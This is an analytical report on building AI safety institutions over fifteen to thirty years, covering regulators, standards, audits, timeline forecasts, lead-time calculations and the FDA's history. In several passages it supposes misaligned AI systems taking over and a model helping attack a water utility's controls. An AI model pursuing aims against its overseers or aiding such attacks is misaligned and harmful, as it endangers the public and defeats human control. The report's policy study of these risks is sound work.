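# Building institutions and norms for AI safety over fifteen to thirty years

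## The strategy and the time it assumes

AI governance is the work of shaping the rules, organisations and customs under which people build and use artificial intelligence. It complements technical AI safety research, which studies how to make the systems themselves behave as their makers intend. One strategy within AI governance is to spend decades building regulators, technical standards, inspection systems, professional duties, norms and international bodies, so that they are working before transformative AI arrives. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world on a civilisational scale, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress or by being able to take over if it were misaligned (had aims that diverged from human ones).

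An institution here means an organisation or body of rules that outlives the people who set it up. Building something that durable takes longer than work such as advising a company's current leadership, but the gains from that quicker work can vanish when the people involved leave.

The argument for the strategy starts from incentives. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda written at Oxford, treats the gravest risks as negative externalities, meaning harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. It names four: entrenched totalitarian rule, war between great powers, superhuman systems with the wrong aims, and a slow erosion of values under competition. A company that delays a model for six months of extra tests bears the whole loss from the delay, while most of the benefit goes to strangers and a less careful rival may overtake it. An institution that imposes the same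 tests on everyone removes much of that disadvantage. Dafoe calls the right institutions "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for handling these risks, a judgement the agenda does not test. "Sufficient" looks weaker than "necessary", because if nobody knows how to make a superhuman system safe, institutions can only hold it back for as long as their authority lasts.

### One unsafe release

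Suppose a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) plans to release a new model in six weeks. Its staff have tested the model for help with biological weapons and found that it offers little. But they have missed that, with a search engine and a few software tools attached, the model can guide a person of modest skill through an attack on a water utility's control systems. Gaps like this are ordinary. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for rules on the most capable models, pointed out that nobody can test a general-purpose model exhaustively, and that users keep unlocking new capabilities after release through tools, prompting techniques and further training.

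Somebody has to notice the problem, perhaps an engineer inside the company, an outside auditor, or an official reading the test reports the company must file by law. The engineer needs protection from dismissal, the auditor needs access to the model, and the official needs a legal right to the reports. Without these, users will be the ones who discover the problem, and some of them may be attackers.

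After someone notices a possible problem, someone still has to judge whether it is real. The company will argue, perhaps correctly, that textbooks contain the same information and that the model adds little. To settle the matter, a competent person with no stake in the answer must run an agreed test and compare the result with a written threshold, all within six weeks.

Someone must also have the power to stop a release. An auditor can refuse to sign and a standards body can withhold its mark, but only a public authority or a court can forbid the release. Which authority holds that power may be disputed. In the United States, federal law can override state laws on the same matter (preemption), so a single act of Congress could end a state's authority over developers. Timing matters more than it does for most products, because a developer cannot recall a model's weights, the numbers that make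 up the trained model, once others have copied them. Meta gave researchers controlled access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and *Frontier AI Regulation* records that users had posted the weights on several websites within a week. Thieves can also take a model before any release. Authority over release alone therefore comes too late, and the rules must also cover training and security.

Last, the developer has to comply. It may do so to avoid fines or the loss of its licence, or because customers may refuse an uncertified model and staff may refuse to work on one. It may also comply because it expects rivals to face the same order, but this is the most fragile of these reasons. *Frontier AI Regulation* lists how long others took to match or imitate earlier systems: about three months for a cheap Stanford imitation of ChatGPT, seven months from GPT-3 to DeepMind's Gopher, and two years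 for an open copy of the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2. The paper notes that these cases may not be typical. Even so, the company knows that an order binding it but not its competitors delays a new capability by only months or a couple of years.

All four steps (noticing, judging, stopping and complying) have to work, so their chances of success multiply. If each works four times in five, independently of the others, all four work together 0.8⁴ of the time, or about 41%. Perfect detection would raise that figure only to 51%, and a step that never works would reduce it to zero. The numbers are illustrative, and in practice the steps are not independent, since a company that expects a stop order to be enforced will look harder for problems itself. Much of the benefit should come from this effect, through releases that developers never attempt. Even so, the multiplication is a reason not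 to build one excellent institution while neglecting the others.

### How the parts depend on one another

| Part | What it is | What it lacks alone |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A public body with legal power to demand information, set conditions and punish breaches | Something to check against, and people able to do the checking |
| Technical standard | A published specification against which someone can check a product or process | Any consequence for ignoring it |
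| Audit | A check of a developer's systems and practices by someone outside the developer | A right of access, a specification, and an authority that acts on a bad result |
| Professional duty | An obligation that comes with an occupation and holds even against an employer's wishes | A body that disciplines members, and legal protection for those who speak up |
| Norm | A shared expectation about proper conduct, kept up by approval and disapproval as well as by law | A way to see breaches, and a cost large enough to outweigh the profit from them |
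| International body | An organisation through which states agree on common rules and may check one another | Enforcement inside any country, which national regulators must supply |

Without standards, a regulator can only ask whether a model is "safe", which is vague enough for a company's lawyers to argue that it is. Standards also need inspection, since companies can otherwise ignore them. The European Union connects standards to regulation through harmonised standards. Once one of these European standards is cited in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal duty. Legislators can therefore write a general duty and leave the engineering detail to specialists.

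It also moves power to whoever sits on the standards committee. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), which compares ways of dividing this labour for frontier AI, considers standard-setting bodies more open to industry influence than regulators are. The danger is a variant of regulatory capture (a regulator coming to serve the industry it oversees) in which independent officials enforce a specification that the industry wrote. The paper suggests that regulators could specify reporting duties themselves, because they routinely collect information.

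The order in which institutions are built also matters, and the literature does not fully agree on it. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, sorts possible AI institutions into coordinators, analysts, developers of policy and investigators, and holds that investigative powers are mostly worth having once a rule is binding. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by contrast, calls for disclosure, monitoring and whistleblower protection so that regulators can work out what to regulate. The two positions are compatible if one separates gathering information, which has to come early, from auditing for compliance, which needs a rule to audit against. Voluntary certification could fill the gap for a while, though *Frontier AI Regulation* expresses doubt that it would be enough for frontier models.

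Norms are the easiest part of the strategy to underrate because they are intangible. Yet legislators seldom ban what most of an industry regards as normal practice. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) identifies the need for consensus on norms as one of the themes in the histories of four earlier technologies.

### Timelines, lead time and leverage

Timelines are forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. A forecast is more informative as a probability for each year than as a single year. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 with an 80% interval from three years to a hundred, so a minister who heard only "2038" would learn very little about what Ord believes.

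Lead time is the number of years from starting to build an institution until it reliably changes what developers do. A regulator that has a statute but no staff who can understand a test report is still in its lead time.

Leverage is how much good a given effort does if transformative AI arrives at a particular time. Together the three terms give a rough formula for the worth of an institution:

V = Σ p(t) × v(t), summed over all years t later than s + L

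Here s is the year work starts, L is the lead time, p(t) is the probability that transformative AI arrives in year t, and v(t) is the leverage if it does. The formula is too strict, since a half-built regulator can still do some good, but it shows where people disagree. Ord makes a similar calculation for writing a book. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI in that time at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. An institution with a lead time of fifteen years loses much more of its value.

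Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough note, says that slow strategies are worth most on longer timelines but argues that some of this work would suffer from delay. That seems true of building institutions, even if advanced AI arrives late, because the steps must happen in sequence, and a bigger budget in year fourteen cannot give a regulator ten years of experience. The strategy competes with emergency preparation for people and money, but the two are logically compatible. Ord, in an interview with Robert Wiblin, urged governments both to hedge against early AI and to build institutions that are slow to build.

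Medium-term timelines put transformative AI fifteen to thirty years from now, between about 2041 and 2056. Forethought's note uses 2027, 2035 and 2045 for short, medium and long timelines, but for a somewhat different event, the full automation of AI research and development. In *AGI Timelines in Governance*, Siméon Campos, posting as simeon_c (2022), divided timelines into before and after 2030. If human-level AI came before 2030, he thought there was a 70% chance that national policy would have no strong positive effect, because advocacy takes years and large shifts in public opinion probably take more than seven. He thought standards and audit systems were only slightly more promising after 2030, since China might by then be in the lead and outside their reach.

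A commenter on that post, alexrjl, objected that nobody should have "a timeline" given the uncertainty, and that it is better to ask which strategies would have helped if AI arrives in a given year. Campos replied that a single person or organisation cannot optimise over a whole distribution of arrival dates and has to pick a date to be ready by. Both points are sound, and the term "medium-term timelines" is useful as a condition to plan around, since one can plan for AI arriving between 2041 and 2056 without thinking that period the most likely.

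### How "short" became "long"

The medium-term range of fifteen to thirty years now lies at the late end of the debate over when advanced AI will arrive, but the lower part of it would once have counted as short. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, describes the change in "'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short", an April 2025 essay in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*. Toner (2025) recounts that before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines thought extremely advanced AI might come within ten or twenty years, while people with "long" ones saw no sign of it coming within about thirty. She recalls an 8,500-word post from 2016 written to justify a probability above 10% for advanced AI by 2036. Today, by Ord's account, many people who hold out for long timelines expect human-level AI in ten or twenty years.

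The shift has happened among people who follow AI closely, but perhaps not more widely. When the essay's opening appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum as *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, one reader described a room of computational physicists who laughed at the idea that AI might soon do their jobs. This is only an anecdote, but it matters for the strategy because legislators and civil servants are more likely to resemble the physicists than the people who follow AI closely.

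The old vocabulary also explains why institution-building appealed to the field's founders. The case for acting on "short" timelines was that preparation, including international agreement on which systems were too dangerous to build, could take years or decades, so work had to start immediately. That plan was realistic with ten to twenty years available, but it is much less likely to work with three.

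### The founding of the field, and the problem of first choices

AI governance became a research field of its own in the second half of the 2010s. Ord remembers meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years ago and not knowing what he meant by "AI governance". Dafoe drafted his research agenda in July 2017 and released it in August 2018 from the new Centre for the Governance of AI, part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The group had almost a dozen members when he described it in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, and in *GovAI Annual Report 2018* he still called the field "in its infancy". Ord now counts hundreds of practitioners. The field grew quickly over that decade, but researchers can build a field without anyone's permission, while a regulator has to be created by a legislature.

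The agenda argued for putting the right principles and mechanisms in place now, while the stakes are relatively low and agreement is easy to reach. Stix saw a drawback, which is that new institutions are hard to change and governments end up using the early ones to deal with whatever AI later becomes. Nobody could forecast in 2021 what AI would require, so the designers of the first institutions would be fixing arrangements for a technology they had not seen. Stix expected a European AI agency within about ten years and thought this left time to influence its design.

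Waiting for better knowledge risks leaving governments without the institutions they need in a crisis. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) concludes from its case studies that governance after a crisis works best when it draws on institutions, expertise and monitoring that already exist. An agency planned with 2045 in mind might therefore be useful in 2030. However, ministers in a hurry would also use a badly designed agency if it were already there. The sensible response is to build early and keep the parts that depend on technical facts, such as tests and thresholds, easy to revise.

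### What the finished institutions must be able to do

A finished set of institutions would pass the following tests, and would pass them before transformative AI arrives:

1. It learns of a dangerous capability during training or testing, even when the developer has missed it or would rather keep quiet.
2. It judges the danger against a written threshold within the weeks available, through people whose income does not depend on the answer.
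3. It can halt the training, internal use or release of a model, or attach conditions, by an order that takes effect at once and survives a challenge in court.
4. It leaves every frontier developer, in every country that has one, with more to lose from evading such an order than from obeying it.
5. It revises its tests and thresholds as fast as the models change, without waiting for new legislation.
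6. It goes on doing all of this after a change of government, a budget cut, or ten quiet years in which nothing has gone wrong.

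## Checking whether there is enough time

The strategy fails if transformative AI arrives before the institutions work, so anyone thinking of spending twenty years building a regulator needs to know how likely that is. Forecasts differ by decades, partly because forecasters really disagree and partly because they are forecasting different events.

### What forecasters expect

The earliest prominent dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, which forecasts what AI will do inside the companies that build it. One of its milestones is the "superhuman AI researcher", which a company has reached when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human team without any AI. A later milestone is "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In November 2026, *Q3.5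 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the group's forecasts much earlier.

Other forecasts concern different milestones. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, forecasts the full automation of AI research and development, and the newsletter Multiplier gives rough figures for his view. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, has a question on the "first general AI system", which must, among other things, pass a long adversarial Turing test and assemble a model car. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI Impacts surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 about when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Ord's forecast, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*,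 is for transformative AI itself.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition |
| Greenblatt, as given by Multiplier | Full automation of AI research and development | 25% by September 2028, 50% by March 2031 |
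| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Ord, for Forethought | Transformative AI | Median 2038, 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI better than leading professionals at non-physical work | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

Different definitions explain some of this spread. AI Impacts asks when machines will be able to do every task more cheaply than people, which includes physical as well as mental work, so its date ought to be late. But the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute both ask about mental work, and their dates are still about twenty years apart.

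Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible and no government steps in to slow it, so its dates are earlier than those in a forecast of what will actually happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 is also earlier than an unconditional median would be, because it assumes that such AI arrives this century.

The early forecasts also change every few months, too often to redesign a twenty-year programme each time. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. By November, Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher had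 moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* by Zvi, a commentator who follows AI closely. Zvi puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks many of the people now revising their forecasts had the evidence months earlier.

Ord advises holding a broad distribution over timelines rather than choosing between short and long ones. He points out that well-informed people disagree, and that most of them are unsure themselves. Kokotajlo is prominent among those who expect AI soon, yet the distribution of his that Ord reproduces, which predates the November update, places 24% of the probability after January 2037. In 2023, Kokotajlo and two other forecasters, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, gave distributions for when remote work would be automated. Their medians were far apart, but the curves overlapped heavily. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast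 later, and Erdil has moved his earlier.

Ord warns ministers against responding to this uncertainty by picking whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it will not. He also warns them against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, which will probably happen only once the events are under way. That would be too late to start building an institution with a long lead time.

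### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. At 80% success, this "time horizon" rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. In April the AI Futures forecasters estimated that the horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months, down from their earlier estimate of five and a half.

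The November forecasts rest mainly on a different METR finding. After examining internal data at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though any figure from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even the most aggressive of their August models had given that less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Most of their simple extrapolations then put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. They published quickly because of the urgency and say that the modelling may contain errors.

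We have good reason to doubt that these measurements describe real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technologist Naam, uses data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. In that data, models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes' work at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, and the OpenAI figure already includes a generous adjustment for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Extrapolations of the METR trend predict horizons 33 to 41 times as long. Benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and much of a researcher's job doesn't fit that description.

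A gap of that size gives institutions little extra time. A hundredfold overestimate is about seven doublings, or a delay of a little over two years at four months each. Slower growth would give them far more time, and Naam finds that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts imply, though his comparison covers only June to October. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. If they are right, progress should slow when spending stops rising so fast. Anthropic could help settle the question, but Naam complains that it made METR redact the most compelling evidence.

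None of this shows that transformative AI is fifteen years away. Naam's data are a strong reason to doubt that it will arrive in 2027, but they are as compatible with 2033 as with a later date.

### What a long lead time costs

If a project helps only when it is finished before transformative AI arrives, then on Ord's figures a five-year project, such as his book, keeps 80% of its value. A twelve-year project keeps 50%, because his median arrival date is twelve years away. He does not work out the figures for twenty or thirty years. This report calculates them below from his numbers, and he has not endorsed the results.

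A lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows the usual bell shape, has roughly the right long tail. It needs a median, which is 12 years, and a spread, σ. Ord's 90th percentile is 100 years, and on a bell curve the 90th percentile lies 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, so σ = ln(100/12) / 1.28, or about 1.65. The chance that transformative AI comes later than a lead time L is then:

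P(T > L) = 1 − Φ(ln(L/12) / 1.65)

Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The formula gives about 38% for L = 20 and about 29% for L = 30. For a twenty-year project to be as good a bet as a five-year one, it must be worth about 2.1 times as much if both finish in time (0.80 / 0.38). A thirty-year project must be worth about 2.8 times as much.

The fit is crude because two numbers determine the whole curve, leaving none to test it with. Below the median it is plainly wrong. It implies a 30% chance of arrival within five years where Ord says 20%, so the comparison uses his figure there. The twenty-year result changes little with the spread, since any σ between 1.3 and 2 gives 35% to 40%, but it depends much more on the median. With the same spread, a twenty-year project keeps 23% of its value if the median is 2032 and 54% if it is 2050. The advantage of the five-year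 project changes less, from about 2.3 times with the earlier median to 1.5 times with the later one, because an earlier median also lowers the value of five-year projects.

On this curve, transformative AI has only about a 16% chance of arriving in the medium-term range, between years 15 and 30, but about a 45% chance of arriving at any time after year 15. The second figure is the relevant one for people building institutions, because an institution that is working by year 15 could also be in place for an arrival in year 40 or year 80. Their strategy depends on AI not arriving before the institution is working, and on the institution surviving until AI arrives.

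Most institutions are of some use before they are complete. For example, a regulator may be able to demand test reports years before it can assess them well. The next table uses Ord's figures, joined by straight lines, up to the median and the fitted curve after it. The middle column is for a project that delivers nothing for the first half of its lead time and then improves steadily until it is complete. The last column is for a project that improves steadily from the first day.

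| Lead time | Benefit only on completion | Benefit builds over the second half | Benefit builds from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 80% | 86% | 91% |
| 12 years | 50% | 63% | 76% |
| 20 years | 38% | 46% | 63% |
| 30 years | 29% | 36% | 53% |

With steady improvement, a twenty-year project needs to be worth only about 1.4 times as much as a five-year one, down from 2.1 times. With a slow start, which is probably more realistic for a regulator that has to wait for a statute and then hire, it still needs to be worth 1.9 times as much. The order of work within a project can therefore matter as much as its total length. A twenty-year programme that obtains reporting powers in year three is a much better bet than one that spends ten years negotiating a perfect statute.

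Ord thinks long projects are still worth choosing after this kind of discount more often than people expect. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for timelines, because a best option is often several times better than the runner-up. A multiple of two is well within that range. But readers have to judge for themselves whether a national regulator is worth twice as much as, say, five years of advising AI companies on their safety policies, because forecasts can't determine that.

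### Where effort has the most leverage

The calculation so far assumes that success is equally valuable whenever transformative AI arrives. Forethought's January 2026 note, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, examines this assumption and describes three worlds, defined by the year AI research and development becomes fully automated.

If transformative AI arrives by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely have built it, and the world will look much as it does now, with no binding international agreement on the technology. By 2035, China could be in front, especially if it can make its own advanced chips, and governments will have had about a decade to get used to AI at today's level. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and AI is part of ordinary economic life. The final acceleration is also probably slower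 in this scenario, because whatever delayed AI until then is likely to keep slowing it. Most of the fifteen-to-thirty-year range falls after 2045, so this scenario is the closest of the three to the world for which long-lived institutions would be built.

Forethought then separates two ways of doing good. *Takeover impact* is the reduction in the risk that AI takes over, multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Preventing a takeover therefore achieves less if a dictator would have run the world anyway. *Trajectory impact* is an improvement in the future without a takeover, for example by preventing a coup carried out with AI, multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens, because the improvement is lost if AI takes over.

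To compare the three worlds, two contributors, Mia and Will, each estimated the chance of clearing four hurdles, given no AI takeover. In each cell, Mia's figure is first and Will's is second.

| Hurdle | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly all resources | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe ruins the future | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
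| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Those people reflect well and can strike bargains with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Product, as published | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

On these numbers, the future is worth about 30–50% more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world, and about 55–90% more than in the 2045 world. The 2027 world is worth less mainly because a very small group is more likely to seize power, and the 2045 world mainly because authoritarian governments have more influence. The note gives the product of Mia's four figures for 2045 as 0.14, but they multiply to about 0.16. This appears to be an error, and correcting it would lower the top of the 55–90% range to about 75%.

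The other weaknesses matter much more than that slip. Will thinks it much less likely than Mia does that people with good enough values will hold power, which is largely why his totals are about a fifth to a third of hers. Forethought calls the note rough and the calculation oversimplified, and says the same exercise on a different day could easily have ranked the short-timeline world higher. It is still useful to ask what else has to go right before a success counts.

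Someone choosing whether to prepare for AI arriving early or late has to weigh the value of the future in each case against how much difference they can make. A person who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point if AI arrives in 2035 would need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points if it arrives in 2027 to do as much good. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would manage that. It doubts that funders would, since new organisations cannot absorb tens of billions of dollars in two years. It concludes that work against takeover has the most leverage if AI arrives in two to ten years, with direct work at the short end of that range and funding at the long end. Work to improve the future in other ways has the most leverage if AI takes ten years or more to arrive, mainly because a takeover is then less likely to wipe out the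 gains.

Institutions can serve both purposes. A body that can halt the training of a dangerous model reduces takeover risk, and one that stops a company's owners or a head of government from using AI to seize power improves the future if AI takeover is avoided. By Forethought's reasoning, the second purpose deserves more weight in a thirty-year programme. An institution built only to prevent takeover would help in worlds where, by this estimate, effort counts for less. It would also be of little use if it had no influence over China, since by the same estimates a Chinese project is as likely as an American one to be in the lead by 2045.

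### Working for early or for late arrival

Greenblatt replied to Ord that most people should still focus on short timelines. Multiplier condenses much of his case into two arguments. First, if AI comes late, many more people, including heads of government, will have started working on the problem, so each person's contribution will count for less. Second, if it comes soon, the companies, techniques and politicians involved are probably the ones we already know, so people can target their work precisely. Greenblatt also thinks that the risk is higher if AI comes early, which leaves more of it to remove, and that work done for short timelines usually transfers well to longer ones, better than the reverse.

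Of these claims, the one about transfer matters most for institution-building, but it is only partly right. A test for dangerous capabilities written for a 2028 model can become the first draft of a standard, and the people who wrote it can later staff an inspectorate. But personal access to a company's current leaders will be of little use in 2040 if the company has gone bankrupt by then. Acting on short timelines can also do harm if they turn out to be wrong. One participant in the discussion of Greenblatt's reply objected that AI companies use the same reasoning to justify pushing the technology forward, arguing that powerful AI is imminent and responsible people must be at the front.

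*Multiplier* shows how much leverage can change the answer. It argues for planning around the date when people will make the most important decisions about AI, which may come before or after any technical milestone. Greenblatt accepted a rough split in which 15% of the importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. The post then triples the weight of the years before 2029, because early work has more leverage, and divides the weight of the years after 2036 by three. After rescaling, the shares become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

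An institution that starts to work at the end of 2036 could therefore influence 40% of what matters with equal weights, but only 13% after the adjustment. The case against slow institutions depends almost entirely on the two multipliers used in that adjustment, and the evidence for them is thin. They come from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and the post says they may be totally wrong.

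The main argument for working towards late arrival is that the effort can grow. In 2009, Ord helped to found Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. Seventeen years later it had more than 10,000 members and, by his estimate, thousands of times the effect he would have had alone. Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, from which much AI safety work has come, at 10–25% a year. Over fifteen years that would multiply it by between four and 28, far more than the factor of two lost to a long lead time. But movements can also fizzle out or change their values, and a regulator does not grow as a movement can. Its staff can train successors, but its powers remain those set by statute. Growth is therefore a better argument for training inspectors and founding a profession early than for passing a detailed statute.

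Work that a later burst of money and effort could achieve can be postponed in favour of work that is urgent if AI is coming soon, because if AI comes later there will still be time for it. This reasoning does not justify postponing work in which each step has to wait for the one before. A standards committee needs experience with a first edition before it can write a good second one, and a treaty body needs years of routine inspections before governments will trust its finding in a crisis. Forethought gives building an AI safety community in China as another example of work that will probably take a long time.

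Whether to focus on early or late arrival of advanced AI depends on how a person expects each to go. Someone who thinks humanity would probably cope on long timelines should worry most about an early surprise. Someone who thinks early arrival means near-certain disaster should focus on late arrival, because only then can effort succeed.

In 2022 Campos set out which strategies would be more valuable if human-level AI came before 2030 and which would be more valuable if it came later. If it came before 2030, he favoured work inside AI companies and outreach to senior researchers and highly motivated young people, because fewer than fifteen companies were in contention to build it and governments were slow. If it came later, he favoured community building, ties with Chinese researchers and, with less confidence, coordination with national governments. The probabilities he gave expressed only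 his confidence that a strategy was better in one case than in the other, and some readers found them hard to interpret.

A commenter objected at the time that Campos was dismissing governments too soon, since the draft EU AI Act already proposed risk management, documentation and human oversight for general-purpose systems. Campos replied that governments can be ambitious on issues the public ignores, but once the public cares, they do the least that will satisfy voters and powerful interests. He expected the public to watch AI closely, and thought the EU was a partial exception because it is less exposed to voters' daily worries. If he was right, the best time to build an institution is before the public cares about its subject, and for AI that time has passed. But his theory gives too little weight to disasters, which can turn public attention into strong laws.

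### The objection that institutions are too slow

Many people who accept everything above would still reject the strategy because they think it would take too long. Passing a law takes years, making it work takes more, and the forecasters with the most detailed models now expect AI to be running its own research in 2027 or soon after. Zvi argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan that assumes more time than that is not a good plan. The objection is correct against a programme that would produce nothing until 2045 and leave no one working on the next three years. But Zvi also holds that a plan is bad if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later than 2027, and long-lived institutions are an obvious fallback.

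Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing better methods, building useful products, and getting firms and public bodies to adopt them. Each happens at its own pace, and adoption is slow because people must change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their factories around them, which took decades. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill, as in medicine, partly because of regulation. If this is right, institutions will have years of ordinary accidents to learn from before AI has civilisational effects.

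Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for effects that depend on millions of organisations changing their habits. It is weaker for AI research, where a few companies build the models and can use them the day they are ready. Naam's figures suggest that even there the work is messier than the benchmarks imply, while METR's finding at Anthropic points the other way. Slow adoption in hospitals also does little to allay fears of a takeover that begins inside a developer. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that power over the world comes through deployment, which people can limit. They oppose policies that would keep powerful AI in a few licensed hands, and prefer to make society resilient to its misuse. Their timetable therefore supports building institutions, but their policy would rule out some of the institutions that other advocates most want.

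People may also slow AI down. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, but their forecasts explicitly assume that nothing like this happens. So far, the industry has moved more towards outside scrutiny than towards delay. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has published a second essay on pacing the frontier, with a five-part proposal for legislation, and that OpenAI has agreed to some form of embedded evaluators.

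On the curve fitted to Ord's forecast, a five-year delay would raise the value kept by a twenty-year project from 38% to about 45%, and a ten-year delay would raise it to about 54%. Both figures are too high, because they assume that the slowdown begins before transformative AI arrives. A long delay would also need inspectors, agreed measurements and penalties, or the least scrupulous developer would take the lead. Some of the institutions that would benefit most from a slowdown would therefore be needed to enforce it, and a first version of them would have to exist within a few years.

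Ord cautions those planning for a late arrival that the world may look very different by then. Large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote, and by 2035 the leading companies, the core techniques and the balance of power over chips may all have changed again. Unemployment might be in double digits, which would make far stronger rules politically possible. People who spent the 2020s warning of imminent catastrophe may also have lost their credibility. He therefore advises against tailoring plans to today's circumstances and against making claims that a long wait would discredit. For example, a regulator that justified its budget by predicting disaster in 2027 would have trouble defending it in 2031.

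## Setting up a regulator

To set up an AI regulator, a country must take seven steps: pass a statute that defines which companies it covers, give a public body the power to get information from them, give it the power to stop a release, fund it, hire experts, write the first rules, and enforce those rules against a company that resists. Legislators could take the first three steps in a single act. The United States took more than half a century to complete them for medicines, and the history of its Food and Drug Administration (FDA) shows what took so long.

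### How the FDA got its powers

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled medicines from interstate trade. A company could still sell a new drug without telling anyone, and officials could act only once the drug was on sale, by going to court. In *United States v. Johnson* (1911), a case about a supposed cancer cure, the Supreme Court held that the ban on mislabelling covered false statements about what a drug contained but not false claims that it worked. Congress outlawed those claims in 1912, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller meant to deceive.

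In 1933 reformers brought a stronger bill to Congress, which argued over it for more than four years. In the autumn of 1937, the Massengill company of Tennessee began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical similar to antifreeze. The company had tested the drug's flavour but not its toxicity, and no law required a toxicity test. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA sent out nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists, who recovered most of the stock. The agency could legally seize the drug only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol, and would have had no case if Massengill had called it a "solution".

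Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938. A company now had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but could start selling the drug after 60 days if the agency had not objected.

The next change followed thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness. It damaged more than 10,000 babies worldwide, many of whom died in infancy. Few were American, because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept the 60 days from running out by repeatedly asking the manufacturer for more data after it applied in September 1960. When newspapers reported the narrow escape in July 1962, Senator Estes Kefauver already had a bill, which came out of hearings on drug prices that he had opened in 1959. President Kennedy signed it that October. Companies now had to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and they could no longer sell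 it until the FDA had approved it.

The FDA gained the power to demand proof of safety 32 years after the first law, and the power to demand proof of effectiveness 56 years after it. It still had to review the drugs that had gone on sale since 1938 with evidence only of safety. It lacked the staff, so in 1966 it engaged the National Academy of Sciences, whose panels reviewed several thousand products. Manufacturers fought the results in court, while public-health groups sued the agency for being too slow. By 1984 the FDA had dealt with about 3,400 products and found some 1,050 of them ineffective.

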